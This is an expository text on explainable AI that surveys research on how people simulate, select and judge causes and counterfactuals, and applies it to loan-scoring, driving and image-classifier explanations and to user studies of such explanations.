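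Mental simulation only works if a person has a model they can run. Everyone has one for billiard balls, from long experience of moving objects. This model is flexible enough that people who had never seen a teleporter had no trouble imagining where a ball would come out of one, though they only had to add one rule to the physics they already knew.

Nobody has comparable experience of the inside of a neural network. If they are told that a certain feature was active, most users can't picture the same network without it and work out what would follow. They may then follow visible connections or rely on their model of other people. People simulate minds as well as objects, for example when they judge whether someone helped or hindered another person. But simulating an AI system this way may give the wrong answer, as it did when participants expected GPT-4o to choose as humans do.

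One remedy is to give users a simpler model they can run in their heads. Gerstenberg suggests that when people can't simulate an event in detail, they might succeed at a higher level of abstraction. The loan formula is one such model, because a borrower can redo the sum with a different income. For a neural network, researchers first have to find a simple model that responds to interventions as the network does, which they test with interchange interventions. If they can't find one that is both accurate and simple, the user will be simulating the wrong system.

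### Letting a computer run the alternatives

Another remedy is to have a computer run the simulations and report the result. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) does this for self-driving cars with a system called CEMA. When a user asks why the car did something, such as changing lanes, CEMA uses a probabilistic model to simulate 100 counterfactual worlds, then selects and ranks the causes of the car's action.

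The ΔP measure, which psychologists use for learning from observation, would be a simple way to rank causes from such runs. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows down in 50 of the simulated worlds, and the car changes lanes in 40 of them. In the other 50, the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, and the car changes lanes in 5. Then ΔP for the slowing vehicle is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If ΔP for the presence of a cyclist is only 0.02, the explanation should mention the slowing vehicle and leave out the cyclist.

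The researchers tested CEMA on four driving scenarios for which earlier work had published expert explanations. It found and ranked causes in line with those explanations, and it still found the right causes when there were many other vehicles on the road. People in the billiard experiments became less certain and less accurate as the number of balls increased, so a computer's help could be most valuable when many objects are involved. CEMA's results also held when the researchers changed the number of simulated worlds or made the probabilistic model less accurate.

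Agreement with experts is good evidence that the explanations are sensible, but only a prediction test could show whether passengers who read them know what the car would have done if, say, the vehicle ahead had kept its speed. A passenger told only "because the vehicle ahead slowed down" knows one result of the simulations but can't run new ones.

It may help to show people the alternative instead of only describing it. In the experiment with the brick and the teleporter, some participants made their counterfactual judgments first, and after each one they saw the clip again without A. Their later causal ratings correlated at 0.99 with their counterfactual judgments, compared with 0.92 for people who gave causal ratings first. The replays may have taught them what would have happened, but they had also just spent several minutes judging whether B would have gone in, which may have led them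 to think of causes in those terms.

Gerstenberg imagines a generative AI system that reconstructs a road accident from video and replays it with a slower driver. Researchers can also change one step in a language model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there, in which case the real system produces the alternative. The replayed accident comes from the AI system's model of the world, and it could look realistic even if that model had the braking distance wrong. Before a court or an insurer relied on such a replay, someone would have to test the system on crashes staged once with a fast car and once with a slow one.

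## Choosing which cause to mention

Picking one or a few of an event's many causes as "the" cause is called causal selection. Replaying a crash with a slower car may show that a lower speed would have prevented it. But the crash would also not have happened if the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement, if the driver had left home a minute later, or if nobody had built the street. A forest fire needs both oxygen and a match, yet people say that the match caused it.

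The philosopher David Lewis called the principles behind such choices "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them. Many philosophers agreed that the choices only reflect the speaker's interests. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, replies that they follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose, such as pointing to the best place to intervene. Woodward prefers dry leaves to oxygen as an example, because Cheng and Novick found in 1991 that people do not consider a factor that is always present a cause at all. Dry leaves are common but not always present, and people still name the match as the cause of a fire.

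### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that people select causes by comparing the event with cases where it did not happen and naming what differs. Someone who asks why the forest burned on Tuesday usually wants to know why it burned then and not on Monday. The air contained oxygen on both days, but the match was there only on Tuesday, so people name the match. If they were comparing the fire with a match struck on an airless planet, they would name the oxygen.

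Peter Lipton, another philosopher, made the idea more precise. He argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. His example was paresis, a complication that only a few people with syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why Jones developed it rather than another patient with syphilis.

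Small changes in wording can change the contrast. In a 1989 experiment, the psychologist Ann McGill asked students why they, or their best friend, had chosen their college major. More answers were about the person's traits when the question stressed the person ("why did you in particular"), and more were about what the major offered when it stressed the major.

The same applies to a classifier. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders and insects in photographs. If it labels a picture as a bee and the user asks why it didn't choose "spider", the program can cite the animal's six legs. If the user asks why it didn't choose "fly", the program should instead mention that the animal has four wings, because flies also have six legs but only two wings.

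### Unusual causes

Often the question does not say what to compare the event with. People then tend to compare it with what is normal, which can mean either what usually happens or what is supposed to happen. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both groups do. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to take down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so if professors are also allowed to take pens. In another version, professors always take pens and assistants never do, but people still tend to name the professor, who broke the rule.

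Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a measure that covers both kinds of normality. They suggest that people judge a cause roughly as follows:

1. *Imagine the situation with or without the cause.* The more normal the cause is, the more often people imagine it as present.
2. *If it is absent, test whether it was necessary.* Keep everything else as it was and check whether the outcome disappears.
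3. *If it is present, test whether it is sufficient.* Let the other conditions vary as they normally would and check whether the outcome still happens.
4. *Repeat, and count how often the cause passes.*

In the long run, the share of passes is:

strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

Suppose someone drops a match in the forest on 10% of days, the leaves are dry on 90% of days, and a fire needs both. On the day of a fire, both causes were necessary, so each has a necessity of 1. The match is sufficient on the 90% of days when the leaves are dry, and dry leaves are sufficient on the 10% of days when someone drops a match.

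- match: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- dry leaves: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The pattern reverses when either cause is enough by itself and both are present. Neither is then necessary, and each is fully sufficient, so a cause's strength equals its probability, which is 0.1 for the rare cause and 0.9 for the common one.

The measure also fits an earlier finding that one cause's rating can depend on how normal another cause is. Suppose Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a certain number, and both happen. The measure gives the coin a strength of 0.99 if the dice had to total more than 2, but 0.51 if they had to total more than 11, and people also give the coin less credit in the second case. When either the coin or the dice would have been enough to win, the measure gives the coin 0.5 for both thresholds, and people's ratings of the coin do not change either.

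Nobody had tested whether people give less credit to abnormal causes when either cause is enough, so Icard and colleagues ran two experiments. In one story, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy are both in a room, or, in another version, when at least one of them is. Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The first experiment, with 426 people, used broken rules, and the second, with 370, used unlikely events. These are the average ratings:

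| The cause | Both causes required | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Follows the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Is unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Is likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The right-hand column is hard to explain if people call someone a cause just because they blame them. Billy does the same wrong thing in both versions, yet breaking the rule lowers his rating when either person alone would have set off the detector. Blame or other motives may still play a part. When both causes were required, breaking a rule raised the rating less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people didn't want to credit bad behaviour with a good result.

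The measure also predicts that when an outcome needs both causes, breaking a norm should raise a cause's rating most if the other cause breaks one too. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in a study of moral norms with 1,000 people and a study of norms about how things should function with 3,000 people. Machine parts can malfunction but can't behave immorally, so norms about function are more relevant to machines.

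### A rival measure

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also hold that people imagine alternatives, but propose that people then judge how strongly the cause and the outcome go together across all the imagined possibilities. In simple cases, this strength is the ordinary correlation. The imagined possibilities stay close to what actually happened. In the version that best fitted their experiments, each condition keeps its actual value 73% of the time and otherwise takes a random value, drawn according to how likely each value is.

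The two measures are hard to tell apart in the usual two-cause cases. The table gives both for causes with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. For simplicity, the correlations leave out the tendency to stay close to what happened.

| Measure | Both required: rare cause | Both required: common cause | Either enough: rare cause | Either enough: common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
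| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Quillien and Lucas therefore designed a game in which the measures make different predictions. A player draws one ball from each of four boxes and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two of the boxes have one coloured ball in ten, and the other two have nine in ten. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. By the first measure, people should give more credit to the likely draws. But the likely draws almost always succeed, so winning usually depends on the unlikely ones, which therefore correlate more strongly with winning. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 out of 9 on average and the likely ones 5.35.

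In another game, players drew from three boxes, with chances of 5%, 50% and 95% of getting a coloured ball, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, people gave the most credit to the 50% draw, as the correlation measure predicts. In most imagined rounds, the 95% draw succeeds and the 5% draw fails, so the 50% draw decides the game. But when the 95% draw failed and the other two succeeded, people gave more credit to the 5% draw than to the 50% draw. This supports the idea that people imagine alternatives close to what happened.

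These results favour correlation, but they come from games of chance with known odds. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues found in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* that the two models fitted about equally well in a story set in a bar. Mike knocks a bottle, Jack tries to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack away, so the bottle spills. When Jack was a skilled juggler who could easily reach the bottle, people rated Mike at 0.69 as a cause and Peter at 0.60. When Jack was slow and could hardly reach it, they rated Mike at 0.80 and Peter at 0.53. A theory based only on forces can't easily explain this change, since Jack never touched the bottle.

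Neither measure is likely to fully explain which cause people mention. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to work out what had happened as well as choose which cause to mention. They showed the usual patterns of selection, but their preferences departed from the model's predictions in important ways. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduced a third model that did as well as the leading ones, though all fell short in some respect.

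### Simple causes and stable ones

People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. In experiments Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, participants diagnosed an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that caused both or two diseases that each caused one. Most people chose the single disease, and they kept preferring it until the evidence for the pair was considerably stronger. This can lead to mistakes. If the single disease affects one alien in 1,000 and each of the others independently affects one in 20, an alien is two and a half times as likely to have the pair as the single disease. Simplicity stopped influencing people's choices when Lombrozo told them outright which explanation was more likely, so they seem to rely on it mainly when they lack that information.

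People also prefer to mention stable causes, which keep producing their effects when circumstances change. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) told people about imaginary animals that got sore antennae after eating a certain plant. For some participants, the plant had this effect whatever water the animals drank. For others, the effect depended on the water, but the link was equally strong overall. People were more willing to say that the plant caused the soreness, and to use it as an explanation, when the link did not depend on the water. Another of their experiments suggested that people see stable causes as better guides to action.

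### Explaining as a way of helping

All of these preferences make sense if people explain things in order to help a listener. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn this idea into a formal model. A listener wants to know why something happened and will later have to choose an action. The speaker works out what the listener would believe and do after each possible answer, subtracts a cost for answers that are hard to produce or understand, and picks the best. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the listener's results:

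goodness = expected payoff after the explanation − expected payoff without it

Suppose a thatched house burns down in a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. A neighbour who knows little about fires asks why. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are equally informative, since each rules out one of the ways the neighbour thinks fires might start. But only the first answer would help the neighbour decide whether to replace a thatched roof.

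Speakers often don't know what the listener is planning, in which case Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in similar situations. In a forest where fires need both a match and dry leaves, adding or removing a match changes whether there is a fire on the 90% of days when the leaves are dry. Wetting or drying the leaves changes it only on the 10% of days when there is a match. If either cause were enough on its own, these figures would swap. A helpful speaker should therefore mention the rarer cause when both are required and the more common one when either is enough, and this is what people do.

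The model also explains when a simpler answer is worse. If two roommates both drank someone's milk and the owner wants to confront the culprits, it is better to name both, unless the second name isn't worth the longer answer.

Listeners can also draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of which cause to mention. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that people who know whether both causes were required for the outcome can infer from an explanation whether the cause it mentions is normal, and that people who know how normal the cause is can infer whether both were required. Even an answer that repeats a known cause can be informative. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late, sees that Charlie is cross, and wonders whether it's also because he forgot Charlie's birthday. If a friend says "because you were late", Bob can conclude that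 the birthday wasn't a reason.

People will probably interpret a machine's explanations in the same way. An applicant who reads "refused because of your debt" is likely to conclude that the debt is unusually high and that the income was acceptable. If the software names whichever input has the largest effect on the score, both conclusions may be false even though the explanation is true. Designers therefore need to make the software choose causes the way a helpful speaker would, or tell users how it chooses them.

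Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows all the causes and wants only to help. A company that explains its own system may not know all the causes and may have other aims besides helping.

### What is normal for a machine

An explanation that mentions what is abnormal depends on what it treats as normal. Suppose the loan system refuses an applicant who earns 40 and owes 30, with a score of 50. An income of 45 or a debt of 20 would have been enough for approval, so both the income and the debt made a difference. Which one stands out depends on the comparison:

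| What counts as normal | Comparison | Result | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical past applications | Income 40, debt 10 | 70, approved | The debt |
| A blank baseline | Income 0, debt 0 | 0, refused | The income, which adds 80 points |
| The applicant's expectation | A friend with income 50, debt 30 | 70, approved | The income, which is lower than the friend's |

The blank baseline gives an odd answer because the income helped the applicant. It also can't explain why the system refused the loan rather than approving it, since the system would refuse a blank form too. A baseline of zeros is convenient for engineers, but it helps explain a decision only if it leads to the opposite decision. Researchers who use activation patching make a similar choice when they pick the second prompt.

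Past applications or training data are a more natural standard, because they show what the system usually receives. But people also care about what is supposed to happen, which these data don't show. Suppose the bank's program subtracts 15 points from the nine in ten applicants who live outside the city centre. The deduction is common enough to count as background, like the dry leaves. But someone who thinks a bank should ignore addresses would probably name it as the cause, much as people named the professor who always took pens.

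If the software finds out what the applicant expected, it can use that expectation to answer the question they actually have. Two people could then receive different explanations of the same decision, both true. But an expectation can be mistaken. If the friend in the table actually owes only 5, the software should tell the applicant that before mentioning income.

### What a selected cause leaves out

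Because many causes are true, a bank can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose an applicant who lives outside the centre earns 35 and owes 5. The program computes 65, takes off 15 for the address, and refuses the loan with a score of 50. The bank writes to the applicant that the income was too low. This is true, since an income of 40 would have been enough, and people find such short, familiar answers convincing. But the applicant would also have got the loan without the deduction, and the letter gives them no reason to ask about it. On this view, selection makes explanations more convincing by removing causes that people might object to.

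The main reply is that every usable explanation leaves something out. Harding and colleagues point out that no explanation can list everything in an event's causal history, and even the researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic cut down their graphs before reading them. An explanation that omits causes can still help people understand a system. In an experiment with draws from boxes, people who heard which draws had caused a win came closer to working out the hidden rule than people who only saw the results or people who heard other information about which draws had mattered.

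A prediction test can show whether an omission matters. Someone who has read the bank's letter would correctly predict that the same applicant with an income of 40 would get the loan. But because the letter doesn't mention where the applicant lives, they would wrongly predict a refusal for someone with the original income and debt who lives in the centre. That person keeps the full 65 points and would get the loan.

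As with the premium card, the mistake shows only if the test includes such a case, and nine in ten of the bank's usual applications come from outside the centre. Explanations tend to leave out conditions that are usually the same, and tests on typical cases rarely vary them. Testers should therefore deliberately vary these conditions, including any that the system is not supposed to use.

The wording of the cause also matters. Harding and colleagues discuss a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", though both are true, because the first also covers crimson targets. Similarly, "your income was 35" tells the applicant little about what would happen at other incomes. "With your debt and address, the program requires an income of 40" is only slightly longer, but it lets the applicant predict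 the result at any income and shows that the address counts.

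## Counterfactual explanations of single decisions

A bank that tells an applicant "with an income of 40, you would have got the loan" is giving a counterfactual explanation. A clerk can work out that number by hand if the bank's rule is a short formula, but if the bank uses a neural network, a program has to search for the number. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) described a search that many later methods build on. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without the company having to explain how its system works inside.

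### Searching for the nearest alternative

The search looks for an altered input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input, such as an income of 28 and a debt of 4.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input. For the loan it is the score, because a bare yes or no would give the search no sign that it was getting closer.
- y′ is the desired output, here 60.
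- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the altered one.
- λ sets how heavily a missed target counts against a longer distance.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by adding up the changes, after dividing each one by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of people's distances from the median value. Suppose it is 8 for income and 4 for debt. The program finds the best x′ for a small λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. For this applicant it gets the following results:

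| λ | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4 | 4 | 56.9 |
| 0.1 | 31.8 | 4 | 59.7 |
| 1 | 31.98 | 4 | 59.97 |

The search is approaching an income of 32, which flips the decision. It doesn't change the debt because gaining one more point of score adds 1/4 to the distance if the debt changes, but only 1/16 if the income does. Clearing the debt would not have flipped the decision, since it gives a score of only 56.

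The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned a race of −1.0 for one student, although the data only used the codes 0 and 1. When the researchers allowed only those two values, it returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance given above, the search changed only the exam scores and, for the students recorded as black, their race. For one of these students, the network would have predicted an average grade if the exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the recorded race had been "white".

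That is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But the explanations for the white students, which came from the same network, did not mention race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

### One decision, many valid answers

Every application that the system would approve is a valid counterfactual for one that it refused. These are four of them for the applicant who earns 28 and owes 4:

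| Income | Debt | Score | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 60 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 2 | 60 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 45 | 10 | 80 | 2 | 3.63 |

Researchers have added several criteria for choosing among such answers. The best known is sparsity, which means changing few inputs. Wachter and colleagues add up absolute differences, which already favours sparsity. Plausibility usually means that the altered input should resemble real ones. Without this requirement, a search on photographs can flip the label by changing a few pixels too slightly for anyone to see. Actionability requires that the person could make the change, so it excludes answers that require them to become younger.

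Diversity requires the explanations in a set to differ from one another, so that people can choose among them. Wachter and colleagues get different explanations by starting the search from several random points. This works for a neural network, where the search can end at different points, but with the loan formula every run ends at an income of 32.

These criteria can conflict. If the applicant's employer will pay at most 2 more, the first answer is still the closest and the sparsest, but only the third is actionable. If no raise is possible, the applicant can do nothing, and a method that allows only actionable changes cannot produce an explanation.

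Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied conflicts of this kind mathematically. Their nine axioms are more basic than the criteria above. Three of them are:

- *Success.* Every decision gets at least one explanation.
- *Feasibility.* The explanation consists of facts about the actual input, such as "your income was 28".
- *Sceptical validity.* Changing those facts, to any other values, changes the decision as long as the rest of the input stays the same.

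No method can satisfy all three properties for every decision. For the refused applicant, the explanation "Your income was 28" fails because the system would also refuse an income of 27. "Your debt was 4" fails because no debt would have been low enough. Citing both facts doesn't help, since an income of 27 and a debt of 3 give a score of 51. A method therefore has to leave this applicant without an explanation or give up one of the other two properties.

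Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms cannot be satisfied together, and that the axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation. Nearly all existing methods produce the same type, which gives new values, such as "an income of 32", that would have changed the decision for this person if everything else had stayed the same. Such an explanation always exists, which helps explain why the type is so common, but the same values may not change the decision for someone else. A friend who owes 10 and reaches an income of 32 scores 54, and the system refuses the loan. A stronger type gives new values that would change the decision whatever the rest of the input contained, but some decisions have no explanation of that type.

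Amgoud and Cooper think that, where possible, people would be better served by explanations that say which existing facts were necessary for the decision. For example, "If it had not been hot, we would not have gone to the beach" covers every other temperature in one short sentence. They base this view on research showing that people like short explanations, but did not test it on users.

### What people change when they imagine alternatives

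Psychologists have studied which changes people make when they imagine an event turning out differently. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car on the way home from work. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route, and in another he had left work unusually early. When people completed the thought "if only", they tended to change whatever had been unusual back to normal. Nobody suggested that Jones could have reached the crossing two or three seconds later, although that would have saved him.

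Later experiments found that people also prefer to imagine changing actions that someone controlled. A man who gets home too late is more likely to wish he hadn't stopped for a beer than to wish a tree hadn't blocked the road. When several independent events lead to an outcome, people tend to imagine changing the most recent one. If two players win only when their coins match, and the first coin lands heads and the second tails, most people imagine the second coin landing heads.

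The standard search adjusts a number until the outcome changes, which nobody did for Mr Jones. Suppose the applicant who earns 40 and owes 30 owed only 10 until last week, when they borrowed 20 to buy a car. The applicant will probably think "if only I hadn't bought the car", because buying it was unusual, recent and under their control. The search instead returns an income of 45, because that change has a distance of 0.63, compared with 2.5 for lowering the debt to 20.

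Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that some counterfactuals help people understand more than others, and that designers should learn from the ones people create. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built several tendencies from human counterfactual thinking into a program that explains smart homes. If a lamp comes on unexpectedly, the program looks for changes that would have kept it off. It discards any that the user could not have made, such as a change in the weather. It ranks the remaining options by how few changes they need, how recent those changes are, how close they stay to what happened, and whether they undo something abnormal. Seventeen people compared the results with ordinary "because" explanations. They preferred the counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem and the simpler "because" explanations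 when short of time.

### People's own counterfactuals for images

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make counterfactual explanations and compared these with computed ones. More than 100 methods for computing them exist, and most are claimed to produce explanations that people would find plausible. But according to a survey that the study cites, only about 7% of the papers compared methods by testing them on people.

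They took 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread and showed them to 42 computer science students. If the network had labelled a 5 as a 3, for example, a student would draw or erase parts of the image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes they could. They also generated counterfactuals for the same images with four standard methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues.

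The students' edits were much larger than those of three of the four methods. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than these three methods did. The fourth method, Revise, also made large edits. On average, the network gave the intended digit a probability of 0.94 for the students' versions, 0.59 to 0.66 for the three methods with small edits, and 0.33 for Revise. The students' versions were also closer to typical examples of the intended digit.

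In a pilot study, five people did the same with 30 doodles. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, they added rotor blades. Three of the methods changed a few pixels in ways nobody would notice, and Revise produced no counterfactual.

These results are strong evidence that people don't naturally make minimal edits to images, but weaker evidence about which counterfactuals explain a network best. The students apparently got no feedback from the network as they drew, so a large edit was the safe choice. The researchers also averaged everyone's drawings of each digit before most comparisons, which may have made the human versions look more typical than any single drawing.

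The two kinds of edit also give people different information. A well-formed 5 shows what a 5 should look like, which the students already knew, whereas an image on the edge between 3 and 5 shows where this network changes its answer. Likewise, if the refused loan applicant learns that an income of 32 would have been enough, they can correctly predict the bank's decision at 35. Learning that the bank approves a typical customer with an income of 45 and a debt of 10 tells them very little about that decision. But a borderline example helps only if people can see what changed, and they can't when the change is a few altered pixels.

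### Changing an input and acting in the world

The explanation "With an income of 32, you would have got the loan" describes what the bank's program would have done with a different number in the income field. But to raise their actual income, an applicant has to find a better job, which may also change other inputs to the program.

Suppose a better job would raise the applicant's income by 3 and let them pay off 2 of their debt. Their score would then be 2 × 31 − 2 = 60, which is enough for approval, even though the income rise is smaller than the 4 specified in the counterfactual explanation. If the job instead raised their income by 4 but was across town, so that they had to borrow 2 towards a car, their score would be 2 × 32 − 6 = 58. The bank would refuse them even though their income had risen by the specified 4.

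Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that changing only the features a counterfactual names is guaranteed to produce the promised input only if those features affect none of the others. They propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

best action = the action A with the lowest cost(A) for which the system approves the result of A

They find the result of an action by applying Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals to a causal model of the applicant's life. In their example, a bank adds a person's salary to five times their savings and requires a total of at least $225,000. Someone who earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000 could qualify with a salary of $100,000 if their savings stayed the same. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to qualify.

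This approach also separates features that people can change directly from ones that change only as a result of something else. People can't set their own credit score, for example, but it may rise if they save more. An explanation that mentions only the need for a higher score leaves out what they could do to raise it.

Karimi and colleagues tried the method on German credit data. A 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classified him as a risk. The nearest counterfactual was the same application at age 38. The best action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 refused people, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the best action for one kind of model and 65% more for another.

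Those figures depend on the researchers' measure of effort and on a causal model they fitted to the data with simple linear equations. A wrong causal model could lead to worse advice than using no causal model. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causal models out, because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also had in mind uses that don't need a causal model, such as finding errors in the data. An applicant who reads that an income of 32 would have been enough, but who earns 33, can tell that the bank's data is wrong. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to cases where the causal model is uncertain.

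This case involves two causal models, one of the bank's program and one of the applicant's life. A counterfactual explanation can be completely accurate about the program and still be bad advice, because it leaves out how income affects debt. Readers may well make their own assumptions about that effect, and they may be wrong.

### Who chooses the explanation

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that counterfactual explanations are far more subjective than they look. Their criticism also applies to the reasons, usually no more than four, that US law requires lenders to give refused applicants. Both kinds of explanation mention only a few features.

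A counterfactual explanation can fail the person who follows it because it leaves out other factors that affect the decision. Suppose a lender considers both income and time in the current job. A refused applicant is told that they need to earn $5,000 more, so they move to a better-paid job. This resets their time in the job to zero, and the lender refuses them again. The explanation was true, but the applicant had no way of knowing that they should stay in their current job.

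The scales used to measure distance are also somewhat arbitrary. For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 30, the first bank's search returned a higher income. Another bank might use the same formula but have customers with similar incomes and very different debts, so that the MADs are 2 for income and 20 for debt. At that bank, raising the income by 5 has a distance of 2.5 and lowering the debt by 10 has a distance of 0.5, so the search returns a lower debt. Neither result depends on which change would be easier for this applicant. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is an attempt to fit such advice to the individual.

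The model may also behave in ways that people don't expect. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five, so an applicant could stay too long. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time the applicant reapplies. Loans also differ in their interest rates, so a lender could truthfully explain how to qualify for an expensive loan without explaining how to get a cheaper one.

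Most of these objections apply to counterfactuals as advice, not as true statements about one decision. The objection about the lender's power applies to both uses. A lender can pick whichever of the many valid counterfactuals suits it. Even a well-meaning lender that looks for the easiest change may hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something unchangeable, such as race. Applicants would then believe that they could have controlled the outcome. Actionability and the human preference for controllable causes both favour such explanations, so a person who wants to contest a decision may need a counterfactual that they could never act on.

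Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. A lender could also learn more about each applicant in order to give better advice, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this means collecting data on people's health, families and plans, which takes away some of the autonomy that the explanation was meant to restore. They would rather require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. They also call for research on what people do after reading such explanations.

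Lenders could instead offer applicants several counterfactuals to choose from, or a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues consider this among the most promising answers but doubt that firms will agree to it, because enough counterfactuals reveal the model. In the loan example, two are enough if the rule is a straight line. If an applicant learns that the bank would only just approve an income of 32 with a debt of 4, or an income of 30 with no debt, the applicant can work out that 1 of income offsets 2 of debt and predict the bank's decision for any income and debt.

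## What users learn from causal and counterfactual explanations

An applicant can work out a bank's whole rule from two counterfactual explanations, but few people will do the algebra this requires. To find out what ordinary users learn, psychologists show them a series of decisions with explanations and then ask about new cases. Many of these experiments compare counterfactual explanations with causal explanations, which only name the feature responsible, as in "we refused the loan because your income was 28".

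### Predicting an app's decisions

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of SafeLimit, an invented app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It applies a standard formula to the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, time spent drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty. In the first 40 cases, participants gave their own answer and then saw the app's answer with an explanation. A control group saw only a description of each outcome. In the next 40 cases, participants got neither feedback nor explanations. The explanations came from the formula, so they were all true.

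| Group | What participants read | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Satisfaction and trust are each the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5. Guessing would give about 50% correct predictions.

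The counterfactual group predicted the app's output better than the control group, but by less than two cases in 40. The causal group scored between them and did not differ significantly from either. Yet people who read counterfactuals were clearly more satisfied, and trusted the app more, than people who read causal explanations.

The control group's ratings did not differ significantly from the counterfactual group's, so this gap may reflect dislike of the causal explanations as much as liking for the counterfactual ones. The causal explanation "Because he drank 4 units", for example, only repeats a number that participants could already see on the screen.

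The counterfactual adds the information that 3 units would have been few enough, so it is surprising that it helped so little. One reason may be that this number, like the income in a loan explanation, applies only to the person concerned. In all three groups, participants got better at cases about gender and a full or empty stomach, but not at cases about units, weight or time. Weight took 36 values in the experiment and time took 60. Warren and colleagues point out that programs for generating counterfactuals treat categorical and continuous features alike, although advice to move a credit score "from bad to good" may be easier to understand than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6.

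The doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) includes this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 people. It concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding slightly more than causal explanations do, and that users prefer counterfactuals. The difference of 2.2 percentage points between the two in the figures above is consistent with a small real advantage.

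### Deciding for oneself, and when the app is wrong

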